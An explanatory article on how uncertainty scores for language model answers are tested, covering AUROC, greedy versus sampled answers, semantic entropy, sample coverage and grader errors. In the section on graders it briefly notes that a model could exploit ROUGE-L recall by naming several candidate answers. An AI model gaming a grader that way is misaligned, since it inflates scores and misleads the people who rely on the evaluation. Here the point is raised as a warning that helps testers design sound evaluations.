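# When the graded answer and the sampled answers disagree: errors in language model uncertainty scores, and ways to combine the two sources of confidence

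## What an uncertainty score is and what it is tested against

Language models write equally fluent answers whether they are right or wrong. An uncertainty score is a number that should be high when the model is likely to be wrong and low when it is likely to be right. A confidence score is the reverse. With a good score, a program can decline doubtful questions, pass them to a person, or look something up before it replies. Some scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Others measure how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times, on the reasoning that a model without a firm answer will give a different one each time.

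Researchers cannot directly observe how uncertain a model was about a question, so they test uncertainty scores against whether an answer was correct. This is a reasonable substitute, but many scores summarise a batch of randomly sampled answers, while the answer graded for correctness is a separate one that the model usually produced in a different way. If that answer disagrees with the batch, the score can look better or worse than it is.

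### The usual test

For question answering, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Take a question from a dataset that supplies a reference answer. TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, is a common choice.
2. Have the model produce one answer, the *graded answer*. Usually this is the greedy answer, which the model builds by taking the most probable next word at every step.
3. Have a *grader* compare the graded answer with the reference answer and return a *correctness label*, right or wrong. The grader may be a person, a measure of word overlap, or another language model.
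4. Draw several more answers to the same question at random. These are the *sample set*.
5. Compute the uncertainty score from the sample set, from the graded answer, or from both.
6. Repeat this over many questions, and measure how well the score separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

The usual yardstick for the last step is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found AUROC in about 60% of them. The curve behind the name plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off moves, but the number has a simpler reading. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as

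$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0),$$

where $g$ is the uncertainty score and $h$ is the correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the lower uncertainty. A perfect score reaches 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5.

Suppose two correct answers have uncertainty scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The correct answer has the lower score in three of them, since 0.2 is below both 0.5 and 0.9, while 0.6 is below only 0.9. AUROC is therefore 0.75. Changing the 0.9 to 90 would give the same result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

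Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) state the reverse in *Semantic Uncertainty*, with correct answers getting the higher uncertainty. This looks like a slip, since they also write that very uncertain answers should be less likely to be correct. They prefer AUROC to measures of calibration, which check whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Measuring calibration would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the right answer, which nobody can add up for free text.

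### How a model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a complete answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is the product of those token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

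*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) separates uncertainty about a single token from uncertainty about the whole sequence. The test above concerns uncertainty about the whole sequence, because graders judge whole answers.

A toy model shows how much the two levels can differ. It answers a question whose reference answer is Paris, and its replies are always two tokens long. The first token is a, b or c, three ways to open the reply that don't affect its meaning. The second is the name of a city.

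| First token | Second token | Probability of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.40) | Lyon (0.55) | 0.220 |
| a (0.40) | Nice (0.45) | 0.180 |
| b (0.35) | Paris (1.00) | 0.350 |
| c (0.25) | Paris (0.90) | 0.225 |
| c (0.25) | Nice (0.10) | 0.025 |

Added up by city, Paris has a probability of 0.575, Lyon 0.22 and Nice 0.205.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step without looking ahead. Here it first takes a, which has a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.35 and 0.25 for the alternatives. It then takes Lyon, which has a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.45. The greedy answer is therefore Lyon, with a total probability of 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. Paris is more than twice as probable, but its probability is split between two openings that are each less probable than a.

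Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises every token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change, a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The most probable token stays the most probable at any temperature, and *Entropy Regularization* (2026) relies on this when it reports greedy accuracy. The toy model's greedy answer is therefore Lyon at every temperature, although the mix of sampled answers changes. At a temperature of 0.1, a single draw gives Lyon about 69% of the time and Paris about 21%, which is close to greedy decoding but not the same.

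That last setting is not far-fetched. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw their graded answer at exactly this temperature, as an estimate of the model's best answer. Others use beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers going at once and so can recover from a bad first step. Published tests combine these choices in different ways:

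| Test | Graded answer | Sample set | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Beam search with five beams | Ten random draws | Word overlap (ROUGE-L above 0.3) |
| Farquhar and colleagues | One draw at temperature 0.1 | Ten draws at temperature 1 | GPT-4, for sentence-length answers |
| Ilia and Aziz | Greedy decoding | Ten draws at temperature 1 | A person, then automated graders for comparison |

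In all three the graded answer comes from one procedure and the sample set from another.

### Entropy, and entropy over meanings

The most common way to turn the spread of possible answers into a number is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ln P(y \mid x).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For the toy model's three cities, it is 0.976 nats, close to the three-outcome maximum of $\ln 3$, or 1.099.

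Real models don't allow this kind of bookkeeping. A vocabulary of $K$ tokens yields $K^L$ possible answers of length $L$, far too many to list. Malinin and Gales therefore estimate the entropy from $S$ sampled answers:

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\ln P(y^{(s)} \mid x).$$

This is length-normalised predictive entropy. They apply it to an ensemble of models, while later work on language models mostly applies it to a single one. Without the factor $1/L^{(s)}$, a long answer would look improbable merely for being long, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues found that it had a large effect on CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA,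 where nearly all answers are a word or a short phrase.

Without the length correction, the toy model's entropy over its five token sequences is 1.437 nats, compared with 0.976 for its three cities. The difference is entirely due to wording, because the formula counts each token sequence as a separate answer even though two of the five mean Paris and two mean Nice.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, removes this surplus by grouping the samples by meaning before computing the entropy. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two into one meaning with probability 0.9 lowers it to 0.33.

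Answers are grouped by mutual entailment. Two answers share a meaning if each one, read together with the question, implies the other. The question is needed because the word "Paris" alone implies nothing about capitals. Kuhn and colleagues use a small classifier trained to recognise entailment. The algorithm takes the samples one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. A sample joins a group if entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new group if none fits. On 300 hand-labelled cases per dataset, the classifier agreed with the human labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many of the answers were nonsense, agreement on CoQA fell to 61%.

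The grouping can go wrong even when the answers are sensible. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service, where some samples gave the year and others the full date. The algorithm put these into separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers were consistent.

The final step adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups. The two papers print different estimators for this step, so anyone who reimplements the score should check which one the code uses. The 2023 formula averages $-\ln P$ over the groups with equal weight. The 2024 formula rescales the group probabilities to sum to one and weights each term by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. With the toy model's exact probabilities, and each city counted once, the first gives 1.217 and the second 0.976. Farquhar and colleagues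 also offer a discrete version for models whose probabilities aren't available, which uses the share of samples in each group instead. Ten samples, with six for Paris, two for Lyon and two for Nice, would give 0.950.

Sampled answers tend to vary more in meaning when the graded answer is wrong. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues counted an average of 1.89 distinct meanings among ten samples per question when the graded answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

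### The label covers one answer, the entropy covers all of them

In the toy model, the graded answer is Lyon and the reference answer is Paris, so the correctness label is "wrong". The entropy is 0.976, which is high for three outcomes, so the test counts it in the score's favor, as a flagged error. If the tester had graded a different answer from the same model, and that answer was Paris, the label would be "right". The entropy would still be 0.976, because the model and its distribution would be unchanged, but the test would count it against the score.

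Santilli and colleagues write an uncertainty score as a function of the question and the generated answer, but entropy does not depend on the generated answer. Ilia and Aziz make the same distinction among the seven scores they test. Some rate the greedy answer specifically, such as the probability the model assigns to it, while entropy rates the entire distribution. Scores for the single answer have other problems, but they at least apply to the same answer as the correctness label.

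One could also change the label instead of the score. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compares two such targets. The first is the distance in meaning between the greedy answer and the reference answer, and the second is the average of that distance over all the sampled answers. If answers are instead marked right or wrong, the toy model scores 0 on the first target and 0.575, its probability of answering Paris, on the second. The second target describes the same distribution as the entropy does. The first is closer to what a user sees if they get only the greedy answer, which is a fair reason for tests to keep using it.

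Entropy can also be low for a wrong answer when the graded answer and the samples agree completely. *TruthfulQA* is a set of questions built around common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on this set, with an average entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. This result fits the claims of Farquhar and colleagues, who aim to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and expect to miss consistent ones. Choosing a different graded answer would not fix this, because the samples themselves give no sign of the error.

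Mismatches between the label and the samples come from the test, and they can arise in two ways. The graded answer may fail to represent the samples, as Lyon does here. *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds its method around this problem. The grader may also misjudge an answer that does represent the samples. According to Santilli and colleagues, grading errors unrelated to the score at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5, while errors that correlate with it favour some scores over others. A single grading error can make the result of a small test misleading. In the four-answer example, if the grader had accepted the wrong answer that scored 0.5, AUROC would have risen from 0.75 to 1.

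## Choosing the answer to grade and checking that the samples cover it

Suppose a tester grades the toy model's greedy answer, Lyon, and then draws five samples. There is a fair chance that none of the five is Lyon, in which case the entropy is calculated from answers that don't include the graded one. A sample set *covers* the graded answer if at least one sample means the same thing. Coverage depends on how the tester chose the graded answer, how many samples they drew, and how strictly they compare the samples with the graded answer.

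### Why greedy and sampled answers differ

In the toy model, greedy decoding misses the most probable sequence, b followed by Paris. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that choosing the most probable token at each step need not produce the most probable sequence.

Searching for the most probable sequence would solve the problem in the toy model, but it can still miss the most probable meaning. Suppose a model gives Lyon a probability of 0.3 in a single wording and Paris 0.2 in each of three wordings. The most probable sequence is then Lyon, but the most probable meaning is Paris, at 0.6. Beam search would tend to return Lyon, even though most random samples would be Paris.

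In a long answer, random sampling also diverges from the greedy answer almost immediately. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing it ten times in a row is $0.45^{10}$, or about 0.0003. Most of these differences only change the wording, but some change the answer. *Control the Temperature* (2025) took worked solutions to school maths problems that greedy decoding had got right, and examined the effect of sampling at the points where a number comes next. In one example, sampling "30" instead of the greedy token led to a wrong answer. Sampling was riskiest where the model's distribution over tokens had high entropy.

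The greedy answer can therefore be much better than a typical sample. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for several models without instruction training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 54.8% right with greedy decoding and 23.4% with one random draw at temperature 1. On TriviaQA the gap was much smaller, 0.686 against 0.625 on an automatic measure of agreement with the reference answer. *Entropy Regularization* reports only 58.2% against 57.3% on GSM8K, with a different training method and a sampling temperature of 0.8. Training that sharpens a model's distribution affects its samples much as a lower temperature does, so the two GSM8K results are hard to compare directly.

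Many testers widen the gap between the graded answer and the samples by drawing them at different temperatures. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) follows Farquhar and colleagues in sampling at temperature 1 and grading an answer drawn at 0.1, and cites two more papers that do the same. In the toy model, Lyon would then be the graded answer 69% of the time but make up only 22% of the samples. Sampling at 0.1 as well would close this gap, but would also remove most of the variation that the entropy is supposed to measure.

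### How often the samples miss the graded answer

Let $q$ be the probability that a single random draw means the same as the graded answer. One draw misses it with probability $1-q$. The draws are independent, so the chance that $m$ of them all miss it is

$$P(\text{not covered}) = (1-q)^m.$$

| Probability of the graded answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
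| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.22 (Lyon) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Five samples miss Lyon 29% of the time. The tester needs 13 samples to bring that below 5%, or 29 for an answer with a probability of 0.1. Here $q$ is the answer's probability at the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, Lyon's probability rises to 0.28 and five samples miss it 20% of the time.

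The same formula gives the expected number of meanings missing from a sample set. McCabe and colleagues consider meanings whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With five such meanings and ten samples, summing $(1-q)^{10}$ over the meanings gives 1.01, so on average about one of them never appears. Missing meanings also make the entropy too low. Across five models and four datasets, McCabe and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy from ten samples was on average below a reference value computed from a hundred.

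When the probabilities of the meanings are unknown, the Good-Turing estimator uses only the samples to estimate the chance that another draw would bring a new meaning. If $f_1$ of the $n$ samples have a meaning that occurs once, the estimate is $f_1/n$. With three samples for Paris, one for Lyon and one for Nice, it is 2/5. If the model has only these three possible answers, the true chance is zero, so five samples are too few for a reliable estimate here. The estimate also assumes that the next answer comes from the same procedure as the samples, and a greedy answer doesn't. In the toy model, five samples miss a sixth random draw 14% of the time and the greedy answer 29% of the time. McCabe and colleagues use the estimate to correct the entropy, which is sound, but to check whether the samples cover a greedy answer, a tester has to compare them directly.

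Across a whole dataset, extra samples can help less than the table suggests. If half the questions have a greedy answer with probability 0.5 and half have one with probability 0.01, five samples miss 49% of the greedy answers and forty still miss 33%. The first five samples cover nearly all the greedy answers with probability 0.5, but covering nearly all of the rest would take hundreds.

### What happens to AUROC when the samples miss

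In their label-confidence-aware paper, Lin and colleagues measured how often the samples included the greedy answer. They tested Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B on CoQA and TriviaQA, with between 5 and 40 samples per question. They counted a greedy answer as covered only if its ROUGE-L score against at least one sample was exactly 1, which requires the same words in the same order. By this rule, the greedy answer was often missing from the samples, and drawing 20 or 40 of them didn't raise coverage much.

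They then computed AUROC separately for the covered and uncovered questions. The last column below gives the AUROC over all questions and comes from a later table in the same paper.

| Model | Dataset | Samples | Covered | Not covered | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | CoQA | 10 | 0.739 | 0.534 | 0.747 |
| Falcon-7B | CoQA | 20 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.721 |
| Falcon-7B | TriviaQA | 5 | 0.712 | 0.620 | 0.690 |
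| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 10 | 0.772 | 0.383 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 5 | 0.749 | 0.510 | 0.619 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 20 | 0.766 | 0.462 | 0.620 |

The table's figures are for semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues report averages of 0.726 for covered questions and 0.577 for uncovered ones, but the six rows average 0.742 and 0.529, so the reported averages either include settings that the table leaves out or contain a mistake. The gap is about 0.15 using their averages and 0.21 using the recomputed ones. Length-normalised entropy also does better on covered questions in five of the six settings, but with Falcon-7B on TriviaQA it does slightly better on uncovered ones. Across five datasets and all the models in the paper, semantic entropy scores 0.661 on covered questions and 0.515 on uncovered ones.

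Mistral-7B's result for uncovered CoQA questions, 0.383, is worse than chance, and length-normalised entropy gets only 0.423 in the same setting. On these questions, low entropy goes with wrong answers more often than with right ones. For example, suppose the samples miss the greedy answer on two questions. On the first, all five samples are Paris and the greedy answer is Lyon, so the entropy is zero. The samples' agreement is good evidence about Paris, but the test uses it to judge Lyon, which is probably wrong because the model nearly always says something else. On the second, the five samples are five different cities and the greedy answer is a sixth. The entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and the greedy answer is as plausible as any of the others. If it happens to be right and Lyon is wrong, the score ranks the two answers in the wrong order, because the right answer has the higher entropy.

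### Whether missing coverage is the cause

It's tempting to conclude that missing coverage causes the drop in AUROC, but Lin and colleagues compare different questions with each other, and the uncovered ones may simply be harder. Their own figures suggest that this is so for Falcon-7B on CoQA. With ten samples, the AUROC over all questions is 0.747, which is higher than the AUROC within either group. That can only happen if entropy does even better on pairs with one answer from each group, which in turn requires the right answers to be concentrated among the covered questions. (This assumes that both tables describe the same runs.)

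Harder questions could lower the AUROC without any mismatch. When samples miss the greedy answer, it is usually because the model spreads its probability widely, so the uncovered questions tend to have high entropy. If their entropies are all high, the score varies too little to rank them well, and its AUROC moves towards 0.5. This wouldn't push the AUROC below 0.5, so the reversed results for Mistral-7B are better evidence for the mismatch than the average gap is. A cleaner experiment would draw many sample sets for the same question and compare those that cover the greedy answer with those that don't, so that the question is equally hard in both groups.

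The matching rule is another weakness, because it makes the test of coverage stricter than the test of correctness. Suppose the greedy answer is "Paris" and a sample is "in Paris". Their ROUGE-L score is 2/3 by the usual formula, which is too low for the sample to count as covering the greedy answer. Yet Lin and colleagues accept an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L against the reference passes 0.5, so "in Paris" would count as correct if the reference were "Paris". The coverage test also depends on wording, which semantic entropy ignores.

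This may explain why 20 or 40 samples helped so little. An answer that 40 samples miss half the time has a probability of about 0.017 per sample, which is very low for the meaning of a greedy answer but ordinary for the exact wording of a sentence. The strict rule may still understate the drop in AUROC, because it counts a question as uncovered even when the samples paraphrase the graded answer. The samples agree with the answer in those cases, so entropy should work normally. A rule based on meaning might find fewer uncovered questions and a larger drop.

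Wording can matter a lot when answers are compared with a reference. *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?* (2021) studied models that answer by copying a phrase from a passage. When the model's most probable phrase matched the reference answer but the greedy answer didn't, the greedy answer was still correct in meaning about 48% of the time. Some were valid alternatives that the dataset didn't list, and others added true information or used words that weren't in the passage.

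The greedy answer can differ in meaning from every sample and still be correct. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) gives the example of an ambiguous question about a date, which has several acceptable answers with different meanings. On a question like this, the samples may miss a correct greedy answer, and the entropy will be high whether or not the model knows the facts. A tester can therefore treat missing coverage as a warning, but not as a correctness label.

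### Swapping the graded answer, and merging it into the samples

Lin and colleagues also kept the samples fixed and changed which answer they graded. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.670 over the six settings in the table above when they graded the greedy answer. The average rose to 0.714 when they graded a random sample, and to 0.778 when they graded the most probable sample from the largest group of answers with the same meaning.

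The entropy values were the same in these tests, so the difference between 0.670 and 0.778 doesn't reflect a better uncertainty score. That difference, 0.108, is slightly larger than the average advantage that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy over entropy that ignores meaning. If two papers grade different answers, their results may differ by this much for reasons unrelated to their uncertainty scores.

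A random sample is always covered because it belongs to the sample set, but grading one gives less than half of the improvement. The rest comes from choosing an answer that represents the set well. When entropy is low, one group holds nearly all the samples, and its most probable member represents almost all of them. Lin and colleagues gave the same explanation. The effect varies. For Mistral-7B on CoQA, grading the answer from the largest group raises the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.802, but for Falcon-7B with ten samples the AUROC rises only from 0.747 to 0.772. For Falcon-7B on TriviaQA, grading a random sample gives a lower AUROC than grading the greedy answer (0.623 against 0.690).

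Swapping the graded answer also changes which questions count as correctly answered. The new answers may be better or worse than the greedy ones, and their errors may be easier to detect. The swap therefore shows that the choice of graded answer matters a great deal, but not how much of the change comes from a closer match between the answer and the samples.

Merging avoids this problem because it leaves the labels unchanged. Lin and colleagues still grade the greedy answer, but they add it to the sample set before computing the entropy. The greedy answer joins the group of the most similar sample if their similarity is above 0.5, and otherwise forms a new group. The average AUROC rises from 0.670 to 0.771, nearly as much as with the best swap. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a score should take the graded answer into account, because only the score has changed.

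If all five samples are Paris, the discrete semantic entropy is 0. Adding a greedy answer of Paris leaves it at 0, while adding Lyon raises it to 0.451. Without the merge, the score would be 0 in both cases. When the samples are already divided, adding an answer they cover changes the entropy less than adding one they don't. With three samples for Paris and two for Nice, the entropy is 0.673, and it becomes 0.637 if the greedy answer is Paris, 0.693 if it is Nice, and 1.011 if it is Lyon.

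Merging the graded answer into the samples changes the entropy less when there are more samples. If all twenty samples are Paris and the greedy answer is Lyon, merging raises the entropy only from 0 to 0.191. The results for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA fit this pattern, with merging raising the AUROC from 0.619 to 0.818 with five samples but only from 0.620 to 0.748 with twenty. For Falcon-7B on CoQA, merging has almost no effect. A tester with many samples would do better to measure their agreement with the graded answer separately than to rely on one extra answer to change the entropy noticeably.

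Across the paper's five datasets, merging raises the average from 0.663 to 0.773. The largest gain is on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, from 0.617 to 0.839, yet Lin and colleagues' comment on SVAMP reads as though merging had done harm there. They also object that merging takes extra computation, because the greedy answer has to be compared with the samples, and that it doesn't account for the model's confidence in the greedy answer itself. Their own method instead compares the greedy answer's probability with a confidence computed from the samples' entropy, using the logarithm of the ratio between them.

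### Which answer to grade

Vashurin and colleagues provide independent evidence on how much the choice matters. They tested many scores twice, once on the greedy answer and once on the most probable sampled answer. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the tester throws out the most uncertain ones. Random rejection gets 0 and perfect rejection gets 1. The figures below are averages over four question-answering datasets. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole graded answer, and perplexity is a length-corrected version.

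| Model | Graded answer | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most probable sample | 0.397 | 0.395 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | 0.356 | 0.409 | 0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | Most probable sample | 0.482 | 0.444 | 0.587 |
| Mistral 7B | Greedy | 0.423 | 0.475 | 0.424 |
| Falcon 3 7B | Most probable sample | 0.479 | 0.343 | 0.627 |
| Falcon 3 7B | Greedy | 0.439 | 0.475 | 0.456 |

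For all three models, sequence probability is the worst of these scores when the graded answer is the most probable sample, and the best when the graded answer is the greedy one. If one paper reported only the first choice and another only the second, they would reach opposite conclusions about whether to use sequence probability.

The reasons to grade the greedy answer are mostly practical. It is reproducible, needs only one run of the model, and was the most accurate choice on maths in Vashurin and colleagues' comparison. But it can depend on a narrow lead at an early token, as Lyon does. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* also notes that the variance of a greedy label doesn't shrink as the tester draws more samples, because the label still depends on a single answer.

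Grading the most probable sample guarantees that the samples include the graded answer, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities and has to decide whether and how to correct for length. Without a correction, this method favours short answers. Vashurin and colleagues found that on GSM8K, Falcon 3 7B got 77.6% right with greedy decoding, 31.3% with a random sample and 20.5% with the most probable sample. Correcting for length raised the last figure to 59.3%. The uncorrected method probably did badly because short replies skip the working that maths problems need. On CoQA, where the reference answers are short, it did better than greedy decoding for all three models.

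A tester can instead grade an answer from the largest group of samples. This is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation and speech recognition that picks the answer with the highest expected similarity to the others. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) writes the version based on samples in terms of a function $G$ that measures how well two answers match:

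$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} G(y^{(i)}, y').$$

If $G$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the sum is the share of samples that agree with $y'$, and the method picks an answer from the largest group. In the toy model this will usually be Paris. If all five samples differ in meaning, the choice is arbitrary. The method works without access to probabilities and suits semantic entropy, since both depend on the same groups. But using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its uncertainty means that an accidental majority in a small set makes the answer look more reliable than it is. Drawing one set to choose the answer and another to compute the entropy would avoid this. The paper recommends a similar separation of candidates and evidence when the samples are few compared with the possible outputs.

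For a product, the answer to grade is the one users will see. If the product returns a single draw at a temperature of 0.7, grading the greedy answer tests the score on replies that users may never see, and on maths it may make the model look far more accurate than it is. If the product samples several answers and returns the majority, the answer to grade is the majority answer. This leaves less freedom than a research benchmark has, but it settles which errors the score needs to catch. For comparing published scores, it seems sensible to report results for at least two choices of graded answer, along with the accuracy of each and the share of questions on which the samples cover it.

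### How the decoding method affects the score

Methods other than greedy decoding and beam search can also produce a single answer without randomness. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared nine deterministic decoding methods on question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. It scored the single answer by its sequence probability and by the average entropy of the model's token distributions, and evaluated both scores with PRR, multiplied by 100.

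Contrastive search, which avoids tokens that repeat what the answer already contains, scored slightly higher than greedy decoding on average. With sequence probability, its mean was 31.4 against 30.5 for Zephyr-7B, and 24.0 against 23.6 for a version of Llama 3 8B trained on human feedback. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the paper reports means of 21.6 and 21.0, but the individual results average 24.5 and 24.6, which would put greedy decoding slightly ahead. Beam search was worse on average for all three models, with means of 26.5 for Zephyr and 14.0 for Llama 3. On TriviaQA alone, the ranking varies by model, and beam search beats both other methods for Llama 3. These results give testers little reason to abandon greedy decoding for question answering.

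The large differences come from methods that alter the model's probabilities. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that the model rates more highly than a weaker model does. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, it cut the PRR of sequence probability from 63.0 to 16.0. SLED, which uses the model's earlier layers to adjust the final probabilities to make answers more factual, cut it to −12.7, worse than rejecting answers at random. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that such methods distort the distribution used to compute the score. A tester could check this by generating the answer with the altered probabilities and scoring it with the original ones.

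Beam search did better relative to the other methods when the Llama 3 model had been trained only on example answers and not yet on human preferences. Hashimoto and colleagues did not test semantic entropy systematically, so their ranking may not apply to it. If the samples stay the same, changing how the graded answer is decoded changes the correctness labels for both semantic entropy and sequence probability, but it changes only the sequence probability score.

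## How errors in grading the answer distort the test

Testers rarely have people judge whether the answer they chose to grade is right. Only six of the 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz drew from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, used human labels. Ilia and Aziz count the other 61 (91%) as automated, including seven whose grader they couldn't identify. Only 14 of the 61 (23%) checked the automatic grader against people, or 14 of 54 (26%) without those seven.

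Language models were the most common graders, appearing in 26 papers. Measures of word overlap appeared in 19, exact or near-exact matching in 14, and measures of similarity in meaning in 11. Some papers used more than one method.

### How graders work and where they fail

Exact match is the simplest grader. It accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. If the reference is "Paris", it rejects "It's Paris".

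ROUGE-L is more forgiving and finds the longest sequence of words that the graded answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision ($P$) is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the graded answer, and recall ($R$) is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual version, F1, combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. The tester then picks a threshold and accepts every answer that scores above it.

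| Reference | Graded answer | Truly | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | Right | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Battle of Hastings | Battle of Bosworth | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Paris | Paris, Lyon or Nice | Wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 |

No F1 threshold grades all four answers correctly, because the correct sentence scores lower than both wrong answers. Accepting only answers with a recall of 1 corrects the grades in the second and third rows but still accepts the list of guesses in the fourth. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by naming several candidates.

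With short references, a threshold on F1 acts as a limit on answer length. If the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, F1 is $2/(n+1)$. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts answers of at most two words, 0.3 accepts up to five, and 0.1 accepts up to eighteen. This probably explains why ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was among the three best graders that Ilia and Aziz tested on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, while ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 ranked in the middle. At 0.1, the grader does little more than check whether the answer contains a word from the reference. Published thresholds for ROUGE-L range from 0.1 to 1.

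Two related measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, can give a correct answer a score of zero because it is too short. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of consecutive words, and BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares runs of up to four. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that widely used implementations return zero when either text is shorter than the longest run the measure compares. BLEU therefore gives the answer "Paris" a score of zero against the reference "Paris". Most reference answers in the datasets they examined are one or two words long.

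Embedding measures turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Paraphrases can score highly, but different answers such as "1912" and "1913" may also get a high score. These measures need a threshold too, and Santilli and colleagues found that agreement with people depended heavily on the threshold chosen. The best threshold also changed from one dataset to another.

A language model judge receives the question, the reference and the graded answer, and states whether the answer is right. It needs no threshold and handles paraphrase, but its verdict depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and, if the judge samples its reply, chance. Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders with human verdicts on 450 answers, each checked by four people. Qwen2.5 72B, used as a judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, came closest to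 the human verdicts, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1.

Human labels have some error as well. Ilia and Aziz had two people grade the same answers, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on ambiguous questions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Grading instructions also differ between studies. Santilli and colleagues told their graders to reject an answer if its extra details contradicted the reference. Ilia and Aziz accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, unless the rest of it was nonsensical. If the reference answer is "Paris", the list "Paris, Lyon or Nice" might well pass under the second rule and fail under the first.

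### Several right answers, and faulty references

Suppose a question has two right answers and a model gives each about half the time. The semantic entropy of its answers is then about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the dataset lists only one of the right answers, the grader marks about half of the sampled answers wrong even though they are all right. The label on the greedy answer then depends on which right answer is slightly more probable under the model.

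Adding the missing answer to the references corrects the labels but leaves the entropy at 0.69. A model that repeats the same mistake every time has an entropy of 0, so entropy still ranks the repeated mistake as more reliable than the correct answers. To measure how well entropy detects errors, testers therefore need to separate ambiguous questions from the rest, even with complete references.

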